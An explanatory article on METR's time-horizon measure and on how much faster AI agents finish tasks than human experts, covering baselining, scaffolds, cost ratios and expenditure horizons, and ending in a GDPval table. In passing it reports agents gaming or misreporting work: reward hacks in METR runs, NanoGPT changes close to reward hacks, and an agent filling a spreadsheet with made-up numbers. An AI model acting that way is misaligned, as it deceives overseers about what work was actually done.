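# How fast AI agents finish tasks compared with human experts

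## How human time and agent time are measured

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI agents can do. An agent here is a language model together with a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and runs its loop of actions. METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. If an agent has a 2-hour time horizon, METR expects it to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours. People often mistake the time horizon for a running time, but it measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent spends on them.

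A January 2026 METR note by one of the method's main authors describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. Because the labour must be serial, a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could each take one. The horizon is often mistaken for the time an agent spends running. METR rejects that reading in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries its estimates, and adds that agents typically finish several times faster than people when they succeed. MIT Technology Review blamed the continuing confusion on the complexity of the measures, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

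### Tasks and time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon and assembled 170 tasks to measure it. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97 of them, which cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning and take people from 1 minute to 30 hours. In one, the solver writes a Python script to convert data from one format to another and has to infer the conversion rules from examples; its human time is 56 minutes. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) adds seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as repairing a language model whose internal word representations have been scrambled. Each counts as 8 hours. The other 66 tasks, the Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files probably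 holds a password. METR wrote them to place early models like GPT-2 on the same scale.

METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer.

To find an agent's horizon, Kwa and colleagues ran it about eight times on each task, marked every run as a success or a failure, and fitted this curve:

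p(success) = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) = 0.5, so h is the 50% horizon. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. If an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, its β is about 0.86 with natural logarithms, and its predicted chance of success on a task twice as long as h is slightly better than one in three.

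The formula doesn't include the agent's running time. A successful three-minute run counts the same as a successful three-hour run. However, METR limits both time and tokens (the units of text a model processes), so a very slow run can fail by exceeding those limits. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data with more flexible curves and also ignored the time AIs take.

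### The speed ratio

Agent time is the wall-clock time from the start of an agent's run to its submission. It includes the time the model takes to generate text, the time its commands take to run, and any waiting on either. The speed ratio is human time divided by agent time on the same task, counting only successful runs. If people take 120 minutes and the agent takes 30, the ratio is 4. METR says it does not report exact agent times because they vary greatly with the company serving the model and the agent's setup.

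The human times can also be wrong, and any error in them carries over directly to the speed ratio. If they are twice as long as they should be, every agent looks twice as fast as it is. METR's trend line is much less sensitive, because a constant error stretches the horizons of old and new models alike and leaves their doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction under a systematic error as large as the spread between one person and another. Evidence that the trend is robust therefore does little to show that a speed ratio is accurate.

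### The human clock

The people METR times, called baseliners, are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. For HCAST, they work in the same computing environment as the agents while METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR pays them a bonus for succeeding and another for finishing faster than other baseliners. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours of work.

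The usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, which is too much for a two-second SWAA task. METR employees instead did these tasks in a custom web app, with a timer that starts after the general instructions and stops when the person answers.

When several people succeed at an HCAST task, its human time is the geometric mean of their times. If two people took 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is the square root of 60 × 240, or 120 minutes, while the arithmetic mean is 150. Completion times are roughly log-normal, meaning that a few people take much longer than the rest, and the geometric mean keeps those few from dominating the result. It also predicts agents' success better. According to METR's January note, the arithmetic mean is about 25% higher than the geometric mean across the tasks.

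Kwa and colleagues had no usable baseline for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so they relied on researchers' estimates, which were based on trial runs outside the strict baselining conditions and on the times of similar tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that in the larger suite of 228 tasks, people typically made about four attempts per task, and 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Estimates are most common for the longest tasks. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it lists at 8 hours or more.

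*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes problems with one of METR's estimates of human task time. Nobody completed the contributor's task under baseline conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester whom the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more if that number was higher. The contributor says the report was honest but doesn't defend the arrangement. METR's dataset lists 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard version. The trend barely changed when the contributor refitted it without any estimated tasks, which is reassuring, but a speed ratio for that one task would still depend heavily on which human time is used.

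RE-Bench does not yield a human completion time, because METR gave its baseliners a fixed 8 hours and told them to get the best score they could. Kwa and colleagues then set the success threshold at the average score of people who had worked for 7 to 9 hours. An agent that passes the threshold after two hours has matched what people achieve with an 8-hour allowance, but it is not necessarily four times as fast, since some of those people may have reached the same score by the fifth hour and spent the rest looking for small gains. The baseliners could also use AI tools, which may have raised the threshold.

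### Overhead and failed attempts

Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines to see where the time went. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit took between 25% and 75% of the time. Suppose a task takes a human 10 minutes, half of it this kind of overhead, and an agent finishes in 2. The speed ratio is 5, but it would be 2.5 if only the 5 minutes of actual work counted. The higher ratio is appropriate when a manager gives a new job to a stranger, who has to do the reading, and the lower one when the person is halfway through a project and has mostly done it already. Overhead on this scale may also partly explain an odd result from Nguyen and Fithian, that for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, human time is a very weak predictor of how hard AIs find them.

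The baseliners also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to forward a network port. Changing a task's setup can also slow humans down while making an agent more likely to succeed. One HCAST task requires finding a fact in a collection of documents. When Kwa and colleagues gave the files and folders meaningless names and made the question vaguer about where to look, the baseliners' time rose from 24 to 53 minutes. OpenAI's model o1 succeeded 50% of the time on the altered version, compared with 34% on the original, because the original wording had led it to search for a phrase that the document did not contain. If an agent took equally long on both versions, its speed ratio would be more than twice as high on the altered one.

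METR leaves failed attempts out of its human times, which has the opposite effect. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, defended the exclusion in episode 47 of AXRP (2026), an interview podcast on AI risk. He argued that people fail because they have never used a tool the task depends on or because they get bored, and that some quit early to move on to tasks more likely to earn them the bonus. In his view, these failures are weak evidence of how long the task takes someone who can do it.

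Still, a competent person who gives up after six hours has shown that the task takes that person more than six hours. Discarding the attempt makes the human time too short, and the problem is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half the baseliners succeed. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* gives an extreme example. METR mostly cut people off at 8 hours, so a task that takes 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100 would get about the same human time from their successful attempts. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, can use the unfinished attempts too. When ErnestScribbler took the failed human attempts into account, time horizons rose by 28–47%. Longer human times would also raise speed ratios, so on this point the usual method underestimates how fast agents are compared with humans.

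### Contractors and maintainers

A larger distortion comes from baseliners' unfamiliarity with the project. METR says that its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because professionals bring far more context to their daily work. Kwa and colleagues tested this with five real issues from one of METR's internal code repositories. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to fix the issues and had outside contractors from the baseliner pool attempt the same fixes. Maintainers then graded the results as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project reviews before accepting. A score of 1 meant that the change could be accepted as it was, 0.75 that it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 that it needed minor changes first, and 0 that it needed fundamental rework.

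| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Contractor ÷ maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1.0 | 16.2 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 1.0 | 13.8 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise the gap as 5 to 18 times, based on four pairs of times from a single repository. The contractor on the second part of issue 9 worked on a slightly different version, and the contractor on issue 8 spent 113 minutes without producing a change that the maintainers would accept. Even so, the gap is far bigger than the choice of mean or the handling of failures could produce.

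Issue 1 shows how much a speed comparison depends on which human is timed. A stage in a data pipeline kept crashing with an error about a missing file or directory. The maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and the baseliner in 81. A hypothetical agent with a speed ratio of 5 on this task would need 81 ÷ 5, or about 16 minutes. It would finish more than an hour faster than the baseliner but take about three times as long as the maintainer, who is the person most likely to do the job in practice. To match the maintainer, it would need a speed ratio of about 16.

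The contractors lost much of their time to unfamiliar tools and techniques. Kwa and colleagues quote one who asked "what is DVC?", referring to a tool the codebase used. The AI models they tested in the same experiment (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all from 2024) were familiar with the tools but handled the wider context of a working codebase poorly. On issue 11, which called for simple comments across ten Python files, no model succeeded in 30 runs, so no speed ratio can be calculated for it. METR advises reading a 2-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in 2 hours, and speed ratios based on the same human times should also be read as comparisons with such workers.

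Being new to a codebase probably slows people down proportionally less on longer tasks, since learning the codebase can take as long for a small fix as for a large one. Kwa and colleagues have a little evidence on this from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. Its annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer with a few hours' familiarity with the code. METR's baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes, and between 2 and 3 hours on two estimated at 1 to 4 hours.

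## How much faster agents are, and where the time goes

METR says that successful agents are typically several times faster than people, but it has published no figure for this. Its January note is no more exact, describing them as "usually much faster than humans".

METR says the agents are faster mainly because they take fewer actions. They can often write code in one go where a person would write some, run it and revise it, and they have less to look up. METR's other reason is that many agents write code much faster than human engineers do.

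The time people spend looking things up can't explain much of the gap. METR's baseliners spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things, but even skipping a third of the work would make a person only 1.5 times as fast. Most of a severalfold advantage has to come from writing code faster and in fewer attempts.

### People and agents on the same tasks

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues hired three freelancers for each of 16 computer tasks and gave the same tasks to four agents. The tasks included checking attendance data, building a model to predict share prices and designing a company's landing page. On tasks that people and agents both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast.

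The agents also took 96.4% fewer actions, or about one for every 28 human actions. Each agent action therefore took roughly three times as long as a human one, and the agents were faster only because they needed so few. The count exaggerates the difference, though, since one logged human action might be typing a short phrase while one agent action might be typing a whole file. How the agents worked is better evidence for METR's explanation. Many of the people clicked through Excel and PowerPoint, while the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even slides and logos, and one short script can replace a great many clicks.

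Applying the 8.5 figure to METR's tasks would be a mistake. The freelancers could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of their recordings involve AI. The agents dated from 2025 and included some running on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Their success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the people's. Failed runs can be fast, as when one agent that couldn't read scanned bills filled a spreadsheet with made-up numbers. But counting only successful runs didn't produce the time saving, which was almost the same, at 88.6%, when Wang and colleagues counted every run.

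For longer projects, researchers have recorded agent times but only estimated human ones. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week that is 80 to 680 hours, so the agent could be from 6 to 49 times as fast. Epoch AI also warns of data contamination, which here would mean that the model had seen gotree's code in training.

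The Decoder, a news site, reported that one MirrorCode run lasted 19 days without human involvement. That is 456 hours, or more than 11 working weeks for a person. Most benchmarks would have stopped it much earlier. Many cap spending at around $1 to $10 per task, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and their runs last minutes or at most hours. Runs that would have succeeded after reaching the cap count as failures, so the recorded successes are the faster ones.

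### The parts of agent time

An agent works in a loop. The scaffold sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far, the model writes a command, and the scaffold runs the command and sends back the output. If nothing overlaps, the total is:

agent time = n × (w + k ÷ r) + T

Here n is the number of calls to the model, w is the wait before the model starts writing, k is the number of tokens it writes per call, r is its speed in tokens per second, and T is the time that tools and programs take to run. Taking fewer actions lowers n. The formula overstates agent time when calls overlap, which can happen when an agent gives parts of a job to subagents.

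In an invented example, a person finishes a task in 60 minutes, and an agent does the same task with 60 model calls. Each call takes 5 seconds, with 1 second of waiting and 4 seconds to write 320 tokens at 80 tokens per second. The calls take 5 minutes in total and the commands take another 3, so the agent finishes in 8 minutes, a speed ratio of 7.5. The writing speed is realistic. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a study of how well agents control their own running time, measured about 80 tokens per second for Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

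Now suppose the task also includes a 30-minute training run that both the person and the agent have to wait for. The person takes 90 minutes and the agent 38, so the ratio falls to 2.4. A faster model would barely help, because even if every call took a tenth of the time, the agent would still need 33.5 minutes, for a ratio of 2.7. Some machine-learning tasks involve such waits. One of the RE-Bench problems that Kwa and colleagues used is to fine-tune GPT-2 into a chatbot, and the training takes the same time on the same hardware whether a person or an agent starts it.

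### Scaffolds and long reasoning

Kwa and colleagues ran most models in a simple scaffold called Modular, in which the model writes one command per step and the scaffold runs it. They used a more elaborate scaffold, Triframe, for OpenAI's o1, which seemed to struggle with tools and with feedback from its environment. At each step in Triframe, the model writes a plan, then three commands based on the plan and three without it. The model then scores each command twice, from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average score.

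That makes 19 outputs per step (one plan, six commands and twelve scores), where Modular needs one. How much time this adds depends on how many outputs the scaffold requests at once. Suppose each output takes 5 seconds, as in the invented task without the training run. If the six commands are generated in parallel, and then the twelve scores are too, a step takes three rounds, or 15 seconds. With 60 steps and 3 minutes of tool time, the run takes 18 minutes, and the speed ratio drops from 7.5 to 3.3. If the outputs are generated one after another, the run takes 98 minutes and the agent is slower than the person. Choosing better commands may save steps, but even with parallel requests, Triframe would need to finish in a third as many steps to match Modular's time.

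The scaffold can also change how much a model writes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and in OpenAI's Codex. Across 98 matched pairs of runs, the model took a median of 1.7 times as long in Codex. On the exam questions, it wrote at the same speed in both scaffolds but produced a median of 1.6 times as many tokens in Codex. It still answered fewer questions correctly there, 43 of 54 compared with 48 in Claude Code. The Codex runs went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, so the scaffold may not account for the whole delay.

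Much of what a model writes is reasoning before its answer or next command, and writing it takes time. On one chemistry question, Fable 5.1 was asked to work for 75 seconds, but it reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock and answered after 15. At 80 tokens per second, ten minutes is about 48,000 tokens. Adding that much reasoning to the 8-minute run in the invented example would more than double its length.

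Slower agents sometimes do better work. When rebuilding programs from a compiled version and its documentation, Claude Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes and reached 96.8% accuracy, while GPT-5.6 Sol usually stopped after about 30 minutes and reached 82.0%. But these are different models, so the extra hour may not explain the higher accuracy. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this more directly by giving the same agent different amounts of time. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to work 16 times longer on a task, it ran about 12 times longer, and its score improved on only 23% of tasks. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs they could classify, the agent put itself to sleep after it appeared to have finished.

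An instruction about time can cut an agent's speed ratio by a factor of 12, usually without improving quality. METR pays its human baseliners to work quickly, so comparing them with an agent told to use a full hour would mostly reflect that instruction.

### Providers, queues and breakdowns

When a provider is busy, the model may start writing later and write more slowly. Through OpenRouter, GPT-6 Astra's steps took a median of 25 seconds each, including reasoning and any waiting. If the 60 calls in the invented example took 25 seconds each instead of 5, the agent would need 28 minutes and its speed ratio would be 2.1, even if it issued the same commands.

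METR doesn't publish exact times because of this kind of variation, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's results suggest the concern is justified. In an early test on the same rebuilding tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code averaged 85 minutes and GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 17.5, with similar shares of tests passed (65.1% and 60.5%). If a person needed, say, 10 hours for such a program, the agents would be about 7 and 34 times as fast. The test can't show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from their scaffolds and providers. Still, METR could publish times along with the setup that produced them, which would give readers something more precise than "several times".

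Agents' forecasts of how long they will take are a poor substitute for timing them. Across the 222 tasks in AgentTime, the median forecast was 15 minutes for each of the three main agents. With no time limit or requested duration, Fable 5.1 took a median of 13 minutes, Astra 10 and Sol 6. The study did not time people on these tasks, so it gives no speed ratios between agents and humans.

Agent times also depend on what the measurement includes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko timed each session from when the agent received the task to when the session ended, so their times exclude machine setup but include any queueing at the provider. Breakdowns can also add time. In one run, the agent's container ran out of memory and lost its connection to the model, and Codex kept retrying until the time limit. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko excluded that run, which would otherwise have made the agent look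 very slow. Checking with the user can also cause delays, and in Wang and colleagues' study, the agent Manus did this more often than the other agents.

METR's own run times are hard to interpret for similar reasons. METR says that the roughly 1,000 runs needed to evaluate a model should take about a day, but that it often has to restart some because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, and one can infer almost nothing from that about how long an agent spends on a task. In January 2026, METR also moved its evaluations from its in-house platform, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. Comparing run times between an older model in Triframe on Vivaria and a newer one in another scaffold on Inspect would combine the effects of changing the model, the scaffold and the platform. Isolating the model's effect would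 require running both models in the same scaffold on the same platform and subtracting the time spent in queues and restarts.

Leaving out failed runs also affects the comparison. In *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark of image-analysis tasks from biology, six agents attempted each task up to three times. Runs that scored below 0.1 out of 1 took a median of 21 minutes, while runs that scored at least 0.5 took a median of 10. But among runs of the same task, time and score were unrelated on average. The most likely explanation is that harder tasks take agents longer and agents fail them more often. If so, leaving out failed runs barely changes the speed ratio on any one task, but it removes many of the tasks on which agents are slowest.

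## How the speed ratio changes with task length

METR has not published a curve of speed ratio against task length. A few benchmarks have timed agents or counted their steps, but there is much more data on what successful runs cost. The ratio stays the same at every length only if agent time grows in proportion to human time. For example, an agent that finishes a 1-hour task in 10 minutes has a speed ratio of 6, and it would keep that ratio if it took 100 minutes on a 10-hour task. If it took only 50 minutes, its ratio would double to 12.

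### Times and step counts

Agents can be slower than people on short tasks. *ClawBench* (2026) covers 153 everyday online tasks, which took people a median of 266 seconds. In successful runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a median of 698 seconds and Qwen 3.5 took 669. The speed ratio is therefore about 0.4, but this is a rough estimate because the agents succeeded on only some of the tasks. The agents worked through a browser, and Sonnet made a median of 61 browser calls per run, or about ten minutes at roughly ten seconds per call.

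Wang and colleagues timed agents that were about 8.5 times as fast as people, largely because the agents wrote programs instead of clicking. So the kind of task can matter more than its length. If the short tasks in a dataset are mostly web errands and the long ones mostly programming, the speed ratio will rise with length even if length has no effect.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer-use tasks, provides some evidence from one domain. Its annotators estimated how long each task would take a skilled user. Agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on 20.8% of the tasks that were easy for people, but on none of the hard ones. They averaged 301 to 450 steps on 18.9% of the easy tasks and 42.9% of the hard ones. Agents do more work on longer tasks, but the step ranges are too wide to tell whether their work grows in proportion to human time. Agents also struggled with 76.3% of the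 hard tasks, so many of the steps on hard tasks probably come from failing runs.

### What successful runs cost

The cost ratio is the price of an agent's run divided by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. Kwa and colleagues priced human work at $143.61 an hour, based on the average salary of a Google engineer at level L4. At that rate, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would, which is under $14.36 for a task that takes a person one hour.

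METR's public data include token counts for most runs, which allow a rough estimate of how cost varies with task length. The data don't separate the tokens a model reads from the more expensive ones it writes, so the estimate can't be exact. Near each model's 50% horizon, the median successful run costs about 3% of human pay for the task, and this share has not risen as horizons have grown from minutes to hours. Among successful runs, cost as a share of human pay falls as tasks get longer. If agents' time changed with task length as their cost does, their speed advantage over people would be greatest on the longest tasks.

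But agents pass few long tasks, and those they pass are probably the ones that take them little work. In one example from METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A speed ratio for GPT-5 at this length would therefore leave out about a third of the tasks altogether.

A made-up case shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an agent is 16 times as fast as a person on half of all tasks, whatever their length, and twice as fast on the other half. It passes nearly all 30-minute tasks, so the geometric mean of its speed ratios on those is 5.7. On 8-hour tasks, it passes 60% of the tasks it is 16 times as fast on and 5% of the others. The geometric mean for its successes rises to 13.6, even though its speed ratio in each group is the same.

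If the selection happens mainly between tasks, as the *BIABench* results suggest, running an agent more times on the same tasks won't remove the bias. Looking at task lengths where the agent passes nearly every task would help. Cost ratios stay well below 1 at models' 80% horizons. This is good evidence that agents are cheap, but it doesn't show that they become more efficient as tasks get longer.

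### The dispute over hourly cost

The best agents may also be getting more expensive per hour of human work. A chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5 shows how each model's time horizon grows as the spending limit per task rises. Dividing the limit by the horizon gives an hourly cost. For GPT-5, this is about $13 at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 at 2 hours. The chart implies the same $120 an hour for a human engineer. At its full horizon of about 1.5 hours, o3 costs $350 an hour. Models with longer horizons tend to have higher hourly costs, so the growth in horizons may partly reflect heavier spending, and affordable agents could fall further and further behind METR's trend.

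The main objection is that the calculation divides the budget for long tasks by a shorter horizon. A model's 50% horizon depends partly on its successes on tasks much longer than the horizon, so the spending limit must be high enough to cover them. Suppose an agent's successes always cost $5 per hour of human time, its horizon is 1.5 hours, and it reaches that horizon only if it can finish some 6-hour tasks. The limit must be at least $30, and $30 ÷ 1.5 gives $20 an hour, four times the actual hourly cost of its successes. In METR's data, GPT-5 passed tasks of 1 to 2 hours at a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a spending limit above $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

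The objection is convincing about the price of a typical success, but a company that capped spending near that price would lose the expensive successes, and the agent's horizon would shrink. The loss seems modest, since horizons still doubled about every three months with spending capped at between a quarter and a thirty-second of human cost, although some models dropped out under the tightest caps. The highest hourly figures in the chart are the least reliable because the costs for o3 and GPT-5 were based on those of o1, an older and expensive model.

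### Cost as a stand-in for time

Even a perfect cost curve would not give the speed ratio. When a scaffold requests six commands in parallel, the cost covers all six, but the wait is only about as long as for one. If a provider halves its prices, the cost ratio halves, but the agent is no faster. An agent may also use almost no tokens while it waits an hour for a program to finish.

Wang and colleagues found that the agents in their study were about 8.5 times as fast as people overall. The freelancers they hired charged an average of $24.79 per task. That was about 26 times the cost of an agent using GPT-4o ($0.94) and about 10 times the cost of one using Claude Sonnet 4 ($2.39), both run in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold.

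The ratio of cost to time can also change with task length. A simple scaffold resends the whole record at every step, so a run with ten times as many steps can make the model read about a hundred times as much text. Cost would then grow faster than time, unless the scaffold trims the record or the provider charges less for text the model has already read. Long machine-learning tasks can have the opposite effect, because they can include hours of waiting for programs to run, which add little to the token bill. The falling cost ratio is therefore only weak evidence that the speed ratio rises.

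### The shortest and longest tasks

On tasks of a few minutes, the time people spend reading instructions raises the speed ratio. SWAA tasks take only seconds, and their timer excludes most of that reading. If a person answers in 2 seconds and the model needs 5, the speed ratio is 0.4. The ratio probably rises between tasks that take seconds and tasks that take minutes, because a single model call takes up a smaller share of the total time.

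For the longest tasks, most human times are estimates. METR's January note reports a colleague's warning that a systematic error in these estimates could distort how much AI progress appears to have accelerated in 2025. The same error would directly distort a curve of speed ratios against task length.

On AXRP, David Rein described a task whose length he thought METR had only estimated. The solver must find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. This requires choosing the right published attack on the original and adapting it. How long that takes depends heavily on what the person already knows. A model that learned the attacks in training could look extremely fast compared with an estimate for someone who has to look them up.

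The people who finish long tasks are also a selected group. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the baseliners as they would for a model and got about 1.5 hours, although METR paid baseliners for up to 8 hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think the payment scheme makes this figure artificially low. Leaving out people's failures lowers the speed ratio on long tasks, while leaving out agents' failures probably raises it. There's no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

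In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. The Decoder reported that METR's estimate of the time horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If the suite has too few long tasks to estimate a time horizon, it also has too few to measure how the speed ratio changes at that length. The longer tasks in METR's November update should improve time horizon estimates, but they will improve speed ratio measurements only if METR also has reliable human times for them.

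Some fast successes may not be legitimate. METR checks for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the intended work. It flags suspicious runs by hand and with language models and keyword searches, and several people then review them. If reviewers missed a hack on a 20-hour task, it would count as a very fast success. A few missed hacks could noticeably raise the average speed ratio on long tasks, where successes are rare.

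### Scores that keep rising

Some tasks, such as making a program run faster, have no natural end. How long they take depends on the score one is aiming for, and so does the speed ratio. In a 2026 note on ways to measure agents, METR defines human-relative cost at a fixed score as:

human-relative cost = s_H⁻¹(s̄) ÷ s_A⁻¹(s̄)

Here s̄ is the target score, s_H⁻¹(s̄) is the time or money a person needs to reach it, and s_A⁻¹(s̄) is the time or money the agent needs. The formula gives the speed ratio at that score if both are measured in time, and the inverse of the cost ratio if both are measured in money, so higher values favour the agent.

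The speed ratio on a task is the same for every target score only if the agent's curve is the human curve stretched or compressed along the spending axis. METR says that on most tasks today, the agent's curve flattens sooner. Suppose that after x hours on one task, a person scores x points and an agent scores 2√x. The agent reaches 1 point in 15 minutes, so its speed ratio is 4. It reaches 2 points in an hour, for a ratio of 2, and 4 points in 4 hours, the same time as the person. To reach 8 points, the person needs 8 hours and the agent needs 16, for a ratio of 0.5.

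METR explains the flattening by comparing research to picking apples. If an agent can reach only some of the apples, it picks those quickly and then runs out. This would also explain why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, since the second run finds little that the first missed. On tasks like these, a longer task means a higher target, so the speed ratio should fall as tasks get longer. The cost data seem to show the opposite, but they cover only successful runs.

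### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed measuring where the two curves cross. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it makes as much progress as a person with the same budget. The agent does better only with smaller budgets. In the example above, where the budget is time, the horizon is 4 hours. The best time to switch to the person is earlier, after the first hour, because from then on the agent gains points more slowly than the person would. Switching then saves one hour of work.

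METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR interviewed two leading contributors, had a language model estimate the effort behind past improvements, and concluded that a further 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including computing costs, and had them start from a record set in March 2026.

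GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of $0. Their apparent gains were noise and disappeared when METR retested their solutions. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with a final speedup of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 reached $3,300 with a final speedup of about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 50% of GPT-5.5's speedup and 60% of Opus 4.8's came from changes worth accepting. Some of the rejected changes were close to reward hacks, such as stopping the training as soon as the model first reached the target.

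These horizons depend heavily on the human estimate:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The human cost may well exceed $2,500, because METR's estimate leaves out much of the contributors' background thinking and the earlier research they drew on. The agents probably cost more than necessary, because METR gave them constant access to 32 graphics processors, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

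The result also shows that an agent can match a person on cost and still take longer. At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. A full $10,000 run took five days, which works out to about $83 an hour. If Opus 4.8 spent money at that rate throughout, it took about 40 hours to reach its horizon, the point where it matched a person on cost. It would then have been about half as fast as the person, counting only the person's working hours, although it could work through the night.

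The expenditure horizon exists only if people overtake agents as the budget grows. If an agent does better at every budget, human-relative cost at a fixed score can still be used to compare the agent with people, as long as they can also reach that score.

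## From task speed to automation and research speedup

A speed ratio counts only successful runs, but people who use agents also have to deal with failed ones. Suppose a task takes a person 2 hours, and an agent takes 24 minutes per attempt and succeeds half the time. Its speed ratio is 5. On average it needs two attempts, or 48 minutes, to succeed, which cuts the ratio to 2.5. Someone also has to check each attempt. If that takes 15 minutes, the average total rises to 78 minutes and the ratio falls to about 1.5.

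The person spends only 30 of those minutes on the task, all of them checking. The job gets done 1.5 times as fast and takes a quarter of the labour. This saves 90 minutes for someone who can do other work while the agent runs, but only 42 for someone who needs the result before doing anything else.

The example assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones, that the checks are always right, and that writing the instructions takes no time. It also assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, which is doubtful, since GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks every time. If the agent instead always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the others, retrying is pointless, and the person should do the task by hand after one failure. The average total becomes 24 + 15 + 0.5 × 120 = 99 minutes, for a ratio of 1.2, and the person spends 75 minutes per task instead of 30.

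### GDPval with and without review

OpenAI researchers made a similar calculation for office work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and had experts compare the models' work with a human professional's, without telling them which was which. On the 220 tasks they analysed for speed, the professionals reported needing 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's work took 109. If a person tries the model once and redoes the task by hand when the result isn't good enough, the expected time is:

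time with one try = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the human time, and w is the share of tasks on which the experts preferred the model's work. If the person keeps retrying until the model succeeds, the expected time is (M + R) ÷ w. Dividing human time by each of these totals gives the following speedups:

| Model | Win rate | Model time only | One try, then redo by hand | Retry until it succeeds |
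|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

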